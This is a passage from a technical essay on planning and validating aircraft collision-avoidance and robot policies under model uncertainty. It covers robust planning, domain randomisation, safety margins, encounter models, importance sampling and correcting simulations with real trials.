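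The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover these results, because the radar-based model differs in structure from all three planning models and so lies outside the ambiguity set. The benefit is an experimental finding about one encounter model. The roughly head-on encounters, in which the true noise went well beyond the planned range, provide further evidence. The robust policy's NMAC rate changed less with the noise than the ordinary policy's did, though it again issued more alerts. Raising the alert penalty to 0.10 halved the alert rate in these encounters and kept the NMAC rate well below that of TCAS.

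### Limits on worst-case risk

An alert penalty controls safety only indirectly. Engineers might prefer to set a maximum collision probability and find the policy that issues the fewest alerts while staying below that limit in every model in the set. This is a *robust constrained* problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines it with any number of constraints, each evaluated in the model that is worst for that constraint.

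With a single model, one can often solve the constrained problem by adjusting a penalty until the policy just meets the limit, much as Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested choosing λ in 2010. This relies on strong duality, which roughly means that for each limit, some penalty gives the best achievable result. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, point out that strong duality fails in the robust problem. Tuning the penalty may then miss the best policy, which is why the method in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* does not rely on it.

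Ganguly and Ghosh also prove that the best policy may need memory, even with a rectangular set. Suppose a delivery robot must average at most one close pass per trip in the worst model. In a corridor, it either squeezes past somebody, which is a close pass and saves two minutes, or goes the long way round. The probability of squeezing past is between 0.3 and 0.7. At the next junction, the robot can save another minute by taking a short cut that always involves a close pass.

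A policy that uses only the robot's position has to allow for 0.7 close passes in the corridor, so it can take the short cut at most 30% of the time. In the worst model for speed, it saves 2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 minutes. A policy with memory can take the short cut exactly when there was no close pass in the corridor. Every trip then has one close pass, and the worst-case saving is 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 minutes. If the probability in the corridor were known, memory would make no difference.

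This need arises with limits on things that add up, such as close passes or alerts. A limit on collisions alone doesn't create it, because a collision ends the run, so every vehicle still moving has had none.

For policies with memory, it also matters whether the model can change during a run. Ganguly and Ghosh construct a policy that just meets its limit against every fixed model but exceeds it when the model can change in response to what has happened so far. They plan against the changing model, which is the safer assumption. Their algorithm adds the remaining allowance to the state and, at each state, chooses the mix of actions that has the highest worst-case reward while staying within the limit.

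The proven upper limit on the number of simulated transitions the algorithm needs for each state and action grows as H⁵/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε is the tolerated error. For 40 steps and an error of 0.0001 in the collision probability, that is about 10¹⁶, even without the constant and logarithmic factors. The algorithm may need fewer, but the limit is too large to be of practical help for collisions rare enough to require that accuracy.

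A bigger obstacle is the theorem's assumption that some policy meets the limit on every run the set allows, not just on average. A run with a collision counts as one collision, which is above a limit such as 0.001, so the assumption requires a policy that never collides. A total variation set can move probability directly to a collision, whatever the policy. Relative entropy sets allow only the outcomes that the planning model allows, but in a realistic planning model even the best policy has some chance of a collision. Ganguly and Ghosh acknowledge that their guarantee on reward can become empty for total variation sets. For limits on collision probability, the theorem currently offers little with either kind of set.

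### Robust planning during operation

When there are too many states to list in a table, a system can plan online for only its current state by simulating a tree of possible futures. Shazman and colleagues developed a robust version of this method, Robust Sparse Sampling. For each action, it samples next states from the planning model, repeats this from each sampled state down to a fixed depth, and then works back up the tree.

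The robust step for a total variation set requires little more than sorting the samples if there is a failure state from which no reward is possible. The worst model moves probability from the best outcomes to the failure state. With 50 samples and a radius of 0.2, the planner in effect replaces the ten best outcomes with failures before averaging.

Shazman and colleagues tested it on a grid of slippery ice with holes, where the agent moves in the intended direction only 40% of the time. The planning model was too optimistic about this in the cells next to holes. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 runs, with a standard error of about 0.01:

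| Error in the planning model | Robust planner | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

With the smallest error, neither planner was clearly better, and with larger errors the robust planner was better. It still did much worse than an ordinary planner with the correct model, which earned 0.249. On another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the unmodelled noise was low and better when it was high.

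These tests gave the robust planner a considerable advantage by specifying where its model was unreliable. The planner used the worst case only in those places and relied on the model everywhere else. On the ice, it also had the exact size of the error. Shazman and colleagues say this size is often hard to estimate in practice, particularly when conditions change over time.

The method requires too much computation for long horizons. In the pole task, the planner looked five steps ahead, with two actions and ten samples of each at every step, which makes 20⁵ or 3.2 million branches. An aircraft system with one decision per second would need to look 40 steps ahead, which would take about 10⁵² branches with the same number of actions and samples.

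## Other ways to make a policy less sensitive to model error

Planning against the worst model requires a set of models and can make a policy too cautious. The right alternative depends mainly on what the designers know about the errors in their planning model.

### More spread in a single planning model

The simplest option is to keep one planning model and widen its probability distributions, for example by giving the aircraft more random acceleration or the pilot a random delay instead of a fixed one. The dynamic programming stays the same, although a random delay adds states because the system must track whether the pilot has responded. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer needed 2.5 minutes to compute a policy with their simpler random pilot model and 11.5 minutes with the more detailed one.

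Adding random variation to the planning model works if real behaviour falls within that variation. In tests with the simpler random pilot models, planning for random delays halved the rate of near mid-air collisions and added few alerts.

More noise doesn't always make a policy more cautious, however. Suppose an NMAC occurs if two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically at closest approach, and the error in the predicted separation is normally distributed. Without an alert, the probability of an NMAC is:

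| Predicted separation | Standard deviation 100 ft | Standard deviation 400 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 300 ft | 0.02 | 0.15 |

If an alert removes the risk and carries a penalty of 0.1, the planner with the narrower noise alerts only when the predicted separation is zero, while the planner with the wider noise alerts in both cases. The extra alerts are worthwhile if the true standard deviation is 400 feet, but if it is 100 feet, only one in 44 prevents an NMAC.

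If the penalty rises to 0.3, the planner with wider noise no longer alerts in either case, even when the aircraft are heading straight for each other, because under its model they will probably drift apart by chance. If the true standard deviation is 100 feet, two thirds of those encounters end in an NMAC. In practice, a system that decides again every second can alert later, once the danger is clearer. The policy that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed in 2011 delays some alerts when the intruder is near the same altitude, until it is clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below.

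Designers can also make a policy safer by lowering the alert penalty, so wider noise has to do better than that. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues proved that if the planning model is correct, no policy with the same alert rate as an optimal policy has a lower collision probability. Wider noise can therefore beat a lower alert penalty at the same alert rate only if the original model is wrong. A fair test of wider noise compares policies with equal alert rates.

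### Planning over a distribution of models

Many unknowns, such as an aircraft's maximum climb rate, stay the same for a whole run, while random noise changes at every step. Suppose an advised climb fails with probability 0.2 in half of all aircraft and 0.6 in the other half, and a collision requires two failures in a row. A single model with the average failure rate of 0.4 gives a collision probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but the correct average is (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20. To get this right, the planner has to pick one model at random for each run and keep it until the run ends.

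Each policy then has a different collision probability in each model, and the designers have to decide how to combine them. They can take the average, or a percentile such as the level that the risk stays at or below with 90% probability. They can also average only over the worst cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. The following invented example has two policies and three kinds of pilot:

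| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with prompt pilots (probability 60%) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Risk with slow pilots (30%) | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Risk with very slow pilots (10%) | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Average risk | 0.0035 | 0.0039 |
| 90th percentile of risk | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.0115 | 0.0055 |

Policy A has the better average and percentile, but policy B has the better mean over the worst cases. If A's risk with very slow pilots were 0.030 instead of 0.020, B would also have the better average. A would still have the better percentile, because the 90th percentile doesn't depend on how high the risk is in the worst 10% of cases.

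The percentile is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed probabilities. If very slow pilots make up 11% of the total instead of 10%, with correspondingly fewer slow ones, A's 90th percentile rises from 0.003 to 0.020, while the mean of its worst 20% rises only from 0.0115 to about 0.0124. Designers rarely know the probability of an unusual model to within a percentage point, so the mean of the worst cases seems the better choice for safety.

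When nobody can supply probabilities for the models, a planner can use *minimax regret*, as Rigter and colleagues do. A policy's regret in a model is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that model, and the planner chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the previous section, adding a hopeless model made the worst-case planner stop alerting, but a minimax-regret planner keeps alerting. In the hopeless model, the cost is 0.51 for alerting and 0.50 for not alerting, so the regret of alerting is 0.01. In the original model, the costs are 0.02 and 0.10, so the regret of not alerting is 0.08, which is larger.

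### Randomised training

Dynamic programming is hard to apply when the model is unknown but fixed for the run, because past observations help identify the true model. Robotics researchers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning instead and change the simulator's parameters from run to run. This method, called *domain randomisation*, normally optimises average performance over the chosen parameter ranges. *UEREBot* (2026), for example, trains a four-legged robot to avoid moving obstacles. The simulator varies the obstacles' speed between 0.5 and 4 m/s, adds errors of up to 5 cm along each axis to their measured positions, and varies the ground contact and the delay between sensing and acting.

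The method assumes that the real world resembles something within these ranges. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) tested which kinds of variation mattered for a vehicle drifting around figure-eight paths. The policy trained with everything randomised succeeded in 75% of 100 simulated trials. The policy trained without random starting states succeeded in 46%, and the one trained without random disturbances to the motion succeeded in 80%, which is close enough to 75% to be chance. Only the fully randomised policy worked on the real vehicle. The simulated trials did not reveal that the policy trained without disturbances would fail, even though they used wider parameter ranges and stronger disturbances to make them difficult.

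*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a similar result. A policy trained without randomisation or noise survived about as often in simulation as one trained with them, although its simulated test had no randomisation either. On the real bicycle, policies trained without them vibrated strongly and fell over immediately.

Some kinds of variation matter more than others. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), success in simulation fell below 70% when training left out variation in the soil or in the obstacles' physical properties, and to about 80% when it left out variation in the camera. These experiments show that randomisation can be necessary for a policy to work at all, but none of them measured collision probability, so they don't show how much randomisation lowers the risk of a collision.

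A policy trained this way may have to give up some performance. Suppose a car must be able to stop within 10 metres, and the coefficient of friction μ is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. The highest safe speed is √(2μgd), where g is gravitational acceleration and d is the stopping distance, which gives 45 km/h for μ = 0.8 and 28 km/h for μ = 0.3. A car that can't measure the grip has to drive no faster than 28 km/h everywhere to be sure of stopping in time. If its training rewards only average performance, it may drive faster and sometimes collide on slippery roads.

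### Improving on a trusted policy

Often a reasonably safe policy is already in use, and the worry is that a new one will be worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for a policy that improves on this baseline in every plausible model. If J_i(π) is the cost of policy π in model i and π_B is the baseline, they choose π to maximise

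min over i of [ J_i(π_B) − J_i(π) ].

Keeping the baseline gives a value of zero, so the best value can't be negative. This means that if the true model is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline. The new policy can differ from the baseline in states where the model is accurate and follow the baseline everywhere else.

A safety test must compare the new policy with the baseline in the same model. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline earns 10 in one model and −10 in the other, while the new policy earns 11 and −9. A common safety test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the new policy. But the new policy is better by 1 in either model, because the uncertain part affects both policies equally.

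Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, and that policy may have to choose some actions at random, which is a drawback in a system that must behave predictably. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as exactly known. This is often reasonable, since the data usually come from running the baseline, but the guarantee no longer holds if the model of those effects is even slightly wrong.

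They tested the approximation on an artificial problem modelled on customers using a website, and averaged the results over 40 runs. When there was little data, the approximation improved on the baseline considerably more than the other methods did. An ordinary policy planned in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline.

*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes a method that needs less computation. It subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, and the system adopts the resulting policy only if its penalised value beats the baseline's known performance. The penalty is γR/(1 − γ) times the model's error, where R is the largest reward in one step and the error is twice the total variation distance. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the penalty is 9.9 times the largest reward, so the system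 will often keep the baseline even when a better policy exists.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for collision avoidance. By the formula Petrik and colleagues use, a problem with 100 states and two actions needs about 15,500 observations of each action in each state to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. An error of that size would hide a reduction of 0.0001 in collision probability.

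Knowledge of physics can reduce the data needed. In another of their experiments, on buying and selling stored electricity, the battery's behaviour was known and only the price was uncertain, so they had to estimate transitions for 10 price states instead of 1,000 combinations of state and action. Aircraft designers could rely on known flight mechanics and use their data to estimate how pilots respond.

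### Estimating the model during operation

The car in the grip example could drive at 45 km/h on dry roads if it estimated the friction as it drove. It would not have to be cautious all the time, but this is dangerous while the estimate is wrong. For example, a car that has estimated μ = 0.8 may reach a wet patch where μ is 0.3. If an obstacle then appears 10 metres ahead, the car needs 27 metres to stop and hits it at 36 km/h. Gentle driving provides little information about the available grip, so the error may not be detected until the car brakes hard.

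Pilots' responses take time to estimate too. Suppose 10% of pilots never respond to an advisory, and the others respond with probability 1/6 each second. After n seconds without a response, the probability that the pilot never will is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (5/6)^n).

This is 25% after six seconds and reaches 50% only after about twelve. By then, there may be too little time left for another manoeuvre.

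In one of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulated encounters, the system advised a descent at 19 seconds and strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The pilot began to follow the stronger advisory at 24 seconds, but the system's estimated probability that the pilot was complying did not reach 95% until about ten seconds later, around the time the system withdrew the advisory. The aircraft still passed 441 feet apart vertically. Wrongly assuming that a passive pilot is complying would be more dangerous than this delay in recognising compliance.

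A system can reduce this danger by weighing all the possibilities, as the 2011 prototype does, instead of acting as if its best estimate were certain. The car could also start at 28 km/h and speed up only as it gathers evidence of good grip, although this doesn't help if the grip changes suddenly.

Replanning helps even if the system never updates its model, because each new plan starts from the vehicle's actual position. *Model predictive control* works this way, computing a short plan, carrying out the first action and planning again. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, by Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, applies it to horizontal aircraft manoeuvres. But if a delay keeps the aircraft from turning for several seconds, replanning can't make it turn sooner.

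Designers can also estimate where the model is unreliable. In *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022) had a robot arm put steel rods into a box and a partly closed drawer. They compared the result of each action with the predictions of several models and trained neural networks to estimate each model's error. Their planner uses a model only where the estimated error is below a limit, and it rules out an action if no model is accurate enough.

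The training penalises underestimating an error more heavily than overestimating it. For instance, if an error is equally likely to be 0 or 1 cm and the penalty for underestimating is three times as high, the best estimate is 0.75 cm instead of 0.5 cm. The networks need examples of real actions that the models predicted badly. These are easy to collect when the worst result is a dropped rod, but much harder when it is a collision.

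A slower version updates the simulator between periods of operation. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes adaptive forms of domain randomisation that use real data to adjust the range of simulated conditions. This can make the policy less cautious by removing unnecessary variation, but it can also remove rare but dangerous conditions if they don't appear in the data.

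### Safety margins and backup controllers

A safety margin relies on a bound instead of a probability distribution. If μ is never below 0.3, a car driving at 28 km/h can always stop within 10 metres, however often each level of grip occurs. A margin can also cover position errors. In *Collision Avoidance Control with Sensing Uncertainties*, Rodríguez-Seda, Stipanović and Spong design an avoidance controller for two vehicles with bounded sensing errors and limited acceleration. Engineers can add the avoidance controller to any stable controller that steers the vehicles towards their normal goals.

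A *backup controller* lets a system use a less trusted policy most of the time. Before each action, the system checks whether the backup could still prevent a collision afterwards under any disturbance within the bound. If it could, the main policy continues, and otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The main policy can then be based on a badly wrong model of other vehicles without causing a collision, as long as disturbances stay within the bound and the backup works as designed.

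With such a guarantee, a collision can happen only if something exceeds the bound, so the collision probability is at most the probability of exceeding the bound. That limit can still be too high. If the probability of exceeding the bound is 0.0001 in any given second, the limit for a 40-second encounter is about 0.004.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how bad the result is when the bound fails. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car that was safe at 28 km/h is still moving at 23 km/h when it hits an obstacle 10 metres ahead. In an aircraft system, a late response can lead to a series of bad decisions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calculated every state that aircraft could reach under a neural network's advisories. When pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, many NMAC states were reachable because the network kept reversing its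 advisories. For example, it might advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb, then switch back to advising a climb once the aircraft had passed above the intruder, just as the pilot began to descend. Preventing a second reversal made these NMAC states unreachable in the analysis, so the system was safe for a longer delay without any increase in the separation distance.

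Margins can lead to unnecessary manoeuvres. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that systems that alert whenever any possible manoeuvre could lead to an NMAC may alert far too often. The extra manoeuvres can bring aircraft into conflict with others nearby. How disruptive a margin is also depends on its size compared with the errors. Rahman gives typical separation distances of about 5 nautical miles for crewed aircraft and 50 to 200 metres for drones. A position error of 10 metres is about 0.1% of the separation for crewed aircraft but 5% to 20% of the separation for drones.

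*Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) measured the benefit of adjusting a drone's safety margin to the situation. The drone follows a simple rule that assumes the intruder will fly straight and picks the heading closest to the goal that keeps a set distance from the intruder. Since real intruders turn, a fixed distance has to be large. The paper instead used approximate dynamic programming to choose a distance between 500 and 2,000 feet for each situation.

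Sunberg and colleagues compared the methods at a setting where 5% of the NMACs that would occur without any system still happened. The adjustable distance caused about 10% fewer course deviations than a fixed one. Compared with a policy that controlled the turn rate directly, the adjustable distance caused 18% more deviations and the fixed distance 31% more. They describe the 18% as the trade-off for a rule that regulators can understand and trust. The test used the same model of the intruder's turns as the planning, so it measures how many extra deviations the margin causes but not how well the margin protects against a wrong model.

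### Choosing a method

When designers have good data on how something varies from moment to moment, as they do for gusts and to some extent for pilots' delays, they should put that variation into the planning model. This has little downside, and the policy will be cautious only where the variation matters. Adding noise just because the model might be wrong is harder to justify, since lowering the alert penalty might prevent more collisions for the same number of extra alerts.

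A distribution of models is more appropriate for a quantity that stays constant during a run, such as the maximum climb rate. If the designers trust their probabilities, the average over the models is a sensible criterion. If they are unsure how common the dangerous cases are, the mean of the worst cases is safer, and they should check whether the choice of policy changes when those cases become somewhat more likely. Without usable probabilities, they can minimise the largest regret or plan for the worst case.

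Estimation works best for errors that show up before they can do harm. An aircraft can measure its own climb rate on every normal flight, but it can measure a pilot's response to an advisory only after issuing one. Even for climb rate, the policy should be safe with a poor estimate until there is enough data. Margins and backup controllers suit quantities with physical limits, such as an intruder's acceleration. They give weaker protection against errors in modelling human behaviour, because a person's response time has no firm limit.

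If an existing policy has a long safety record, designers can protect that record by changing the policy only where the improvement is clear. This makes most sense when they know much more about the situations where they want to change the policy than about the rest. A new system has no such record, and copying an old policy into it may only preserve that policy's faults.

Designers can combine these methods. A drone could plan with a model that includes random gusts, estimate its own climb rate in normal flight, and hand over to a backup controller if an intruder comes too close. None of this ensures safety if the designers have left out something important, such as a second intruder. A wider margin may still help by leaving more room to manoeuvre, but nobody can calculate how wide it should be without a model of the second intruder.

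## How to choose and check the evaluation model

Measured risk is exact only for the evaluation model. As an estimate of real-world risk, it can be no better than that model. Testing a policy in its own planning model can't reveal any mismatch, because predicted and measured risk then differ only by chance. In the earlier pilot example, the policy that alerts 5 seconds ahead would show zero risk even after a billion runs with fixed-delay pilots, but ten runs with randomly delayed pilots would have a 98% chance of including at least one collision.

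A test in the planning model can still catch programming errors and badly chosen penalties, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou's analysis of ACAS X did. To find mismatch, designers need an evaluation model that differs from the planning model in the assumptions they trust least. For aircraft, these assumptions are mostly about how pilots respond and how the intruder moves.

### Building an encounter model from radar data

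*A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) points out that simulated encounters have to resemble real ones in their geometry and motion. Katz and colleagues describe how modellers built the US encounter models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks. The modellers searched the tracks for aircraft that came close to each other, extracted variables such as altitude, speed, vertical rate and turn rate, and fitted a probability distribution to all the variables together. Fitting each one separately would lose relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster, and the model would generate airliner speeds at the altitudes of small propeller planes.

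The result is usually a pair of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. A simulator draws the starting situation from one network, then draws and applies changes from the other at each time step until the encounter ends.

If air traffic controllers are in contact with the aircraft, their instructions can affect both flight paths, so a *correlated* model generates the two paths jointly. If the pilots are flying by sight without controllers' help, an *uncorrelated* model generates each path independently.

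### What an encounter model can miss

*Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) compares the older radar-based model with newer ones based on the positions that aircraft broadcast. The radar-based model includes nothing below 500 feet, where radar positions are too uncertain, while the newer models go down to 50 feet. The older model also mixes all types of aircraft. Its overlap with helicopters is 88% to 95% for how aircraft accelerate, climb and turn, but only 50% for the combination of altitude and airspace class. A drone system tested only in the older model would therefore meet intruders that move realistically but too rarely fly at the low altitudes helicopters use. Underhill and Weinert recommend testing with several models.

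The models also lose detail within each altitude band. Aircraft at 600 and 1,000 feet both fall in the band from 500 to 1,200 feet, and the simulator treats every altitude in that band as equally likely. If real traffic gathers near 1,000 feet, the simulated traffic will be too spread out.

According to *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020), neither generation of models records where or when the traffic flew. The models can give the probability of an NMAC per encounter but not the number of encounters per flight hour. If the probability of an NMAC is 0.0001 per encounter, an aircraft with one encounter every 1,000 hours has an NMAC every 10 million hours on average, and one with ten times as many encounters has an NMAC every million hours.

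Radar data can't show how pilots will respond to a system nobody has flown with yet, so the simulator needs a separate model of their responses. Even a very realistic encounter model can't make up for a poor response model. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), for example, the simulator takes the pilots' intended flight paths from an encounter model, uses another model for their response to advisories, and assumes sensors without noise.

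An encounter model that suits one system may not suit another. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to trigger last-minute avoidance may not suit a system that is supposed to keep aircraft well apart.

### Sampling error and model error

In the textbook test with three collisions in 10,000 runs, *Policy Validation* gives a standard error of 0.000173 for an estimate of 0.0003, which is 58% of the estimate. For a rare event with probability p, the relative standard error over n runs is about

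1/√(np).

A test of n runs with collision probability p produces np collisions on average, and the precision of the estimated probability depends on how many occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 collisions, which means a million runs if the probability is one in 10,000 and 100 billion runs if it is one in a billion.

More runs reduce sampling error but not the error in the evaluation model itself, so a simulation's confidence interval can be very narrow and still exclude the real risk. If the risk is 0.0001, engineers could use 100 million runs to estimate it to within 1% in one model or to within 10% in each of 100 different models, and the second option would nearly always be more informative.

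### Importance sampling

Engineers can reduce the number of runs they need by making collisions more common in the simulation and then correcting for this. In the grid example, the aircraft collides if two climbs in a row fail, each with a probability of 0.2, so the true risk is 0.2² = 0.04. Suppose we simulate a failure rate of 0.5 instead. A quarter of the runs then end in a collision, and these runs are (0.5/0.2)² = 6.25 times as common as they should be. We count each as 1/6.25 = 0.16 of a collision, which gives an estimate of 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, equal to the true risk.

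*Importance sampling* weights each run of an altered simulation by its likelihood under the evaluation model divided by its likelihood under the altered simulation. *Policy Validation* applies the method to encounters that begin 20 seconds before closest approach. Its altered simulation starts more often from dangerous states, in proportion to a collision probability calculated beforehand by dynamic programming. In 50,000 runs it produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 in ordinary simulation, and its estimate was close to the final value after 10,000 runs.

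The altered simulation must be able to produce every collision possible in the evaluation model. If it leaves out one kind, the estimate will be too low on average, and the results may not show it. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) recommends drawing some of the runs from the unaltered model to guard against unforeseen kinds of collision. This also limits the weights. If a fifth of the runs come from the unaltered model, for example, no weight can exceed 5. In Schmerling's example, an aeroplane following a planned path has a 0.4% chance of hitting an obstacle. The method gave a usable estimate from fewer than 500 runs. Ordinary simulation would have produced about two collisions in that many runs.

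### Using stored runs to test another model

The same correction can estimate the risk in a second evaluation model without new simulations. If climbs fail with probability 0.4 in the second model, we reuse the grid runs and change only their weights. A run with two failures now counts as (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64 of a collision, and the estimate becomes 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is again correct. This works as long as the policy stays the same and we can calculate the probability of each stored run in both models.

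Reweighting fails if the second model allows runs that the stored simulation couldn't produce. Suppose the stored runs use the 5-second policy with pilots who always take 5 seconds. None of them contains a collision, so the estimated risk for random pilots is zero whatever the weights, and so is the standard error, although the true risk is 0.335. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here every weight is 0.067, the probability that a random pilot takes exactly 5 seconds, so the stored runs represent less than 7% of what can happen in the second model.

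For the same reason, reweighting usually can't handle a change in something that isn't random, such as the aircraft's maximum acceleration. With a different limit, the aircraft follows paths that were impossible before.

Reweighting can also fail when every run is possible in both models, because a few runs may receive nearly all the weight. As a rough guide, the number of stored runs divided by the average squared weight gives the number of ordinary runs they are worth. Suppose an aircraft's acceleration includes normally distributed noise at each of 40 steps, and we want to use 10,000 stored runs to test a different noise level:

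| Standard deviation of the noise in the second model | What 10,000 stored runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% larger | 8,100 runs |
| 25% larger | 5 runs |
| 20% smaller | 620 runs |

If the noise's standard deviation is more than about 41% larger than in the stored runs, the average squared weight is infinite and the rule gives no usable number. It is therefore better to store runs with more noise than expected and reweight them to lower noise levels than the reverse. For anything more than a small change, a new simulation is usually safer.

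### Testing across a range of models

Since nobody knows the correct evaluation model, engineers can vary a doubtful parameter and plot the risk against it. *Policy Validation* does this for the aircraft's acceleration limit, as described earlier. For the invented system that alerts 28 seconds ahead, the doubtful parameter is the pilots' average delay:

| Average delay | Collision probability |
|---|---|
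| 3 s | 0.0002 |
| 5 s | 0.005 |
| 7 s | 0.021 |
| 10 s | 0.063 |

If the highest acceptable risk is 0.01, the average delay has to be below 5.8 seconds. The designers then know what to measure and how precisely. An estimate of 5 seconds, give or take 2, isn't precise enough, because the true average could be above 5.8. A curve for one parameter can still miss the effect of combinations, such as slow pilots in aircraft that also climb slowly, so engineers should vary parameters together when several might be wrong at once.

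A map of the risk from each starting state shows where a policy is weak. The textbook's crude policy, which considers only altitude and time, has a high risk when the aircraft is climbing at 5 m/s, the intruder is below and more than 20 seconds remain. *Policy Validation* attributes this partly to the policy ignoring the vertical rate. A single overall probability would not have revealed the cause. If the distribution of starting states turns out to be wrong, the map is still valid, and engineers can average it again with a better distribution.

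Engineers can also search for the most likely failure. The method in *Policy Validation* replaces chance with an opponent that chooses each next state and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that state's probability. The penalties in a run add up to the negative logarithm of the run's probability, so the collision run with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one. Because nothing is random any more, a standard route-finding algorithm can solve small problems. For large simulators, *adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first applications, according to Katz and colleagues.

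People then have to judge whether the failure is plausible enough to matter. A low probability for the most likely collision is only weak reassurance, because less likely collisions can add up. If the most likely collision has a probability of 0.00001 and a thousand others have a probability of 0.000001 each, the total risk is about 0.001, a hundred times higher. The search also can't find a failure that can't happen in the simulator.

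If the failure is serious, the textbook suggests adding stronger manoeuvres, changing the penalties, using a finer grid or not deploying the system. It also suggests raising the acceleration limit in the model, which helps only if the real aircraft can accelerate that hard.

### When simulators agree

How much support a result gains from being repeated in several simulators depends on how the simulators differ. Suppose two simulators with different flight dynamics and sensor models both give a collision risk of 0.0001, and both assume that pilots always follow the advisory. If 5% of real pilots ignore it, and 1% of those encounters end in a collision, the real risk is about 0.0006, six times the simulated value. A third simulator with the same assumption would not reveal this error.

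Underhill and Weinert's comparison is an example of partial independence. The radar-based model and the newer models of single-engine aeroplanes use different data, but their distributions of acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate overlap by 90% to 99%. This is good evidence that the source of the tracks makes little difference. Underhill and Weinert conclude that the overlap also supports the validity of earlier safety studies, which goes further than the comparison justifies. Both kinds of model were trained only on aircraft with transponders, use almost the same variables and bands, and generate the two aircraft independently. If any of these choices is a mistake, the models could agree perfectly and still share the error. An earlier comparison with plain radar tracks covered aircraft without transponders, but only for the older model.

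### Correcting simulations with real trials

Real trials don't depend on the simulator's assumptions, but they are expensive, and dangerous ones can't be run. Katz and colleagues report that the team behind the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, always with safe separation, and used the data to update and validate the simulators. A later nine-month trial in normal operations showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes.

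A small number of real trials can also correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. They run some trials both on the real robot and in simulation, under matching conditions. The estimate of the real average is

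average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 65% of the time in reality and 78% in simulation. The simulator overestimates success by 13 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 67%.

The correction has sampling error, which depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from trial to trial. If the two scores have the same variance, the difference has a lower variance than the real score only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the real trials alone, so it would be better to leave the simulator out.

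Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and had to pick up other toy kitchen items. They scored each object from 0 to 1, averaged over five real starting positions, and simulated 20 slightly different positions for each real one. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for that width by over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When they restricted that policy's starting positions to three easy ones, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

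More simulation soon stops helping because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the correction. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred to few thousand simulated trials. After that, only more real trials or a better simulator could narrow the interval.

The interval is valid for any finite number of trials and any simulator, however bad, provided the paired and simulated cases are random samples from the same distribution. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for fine robot manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

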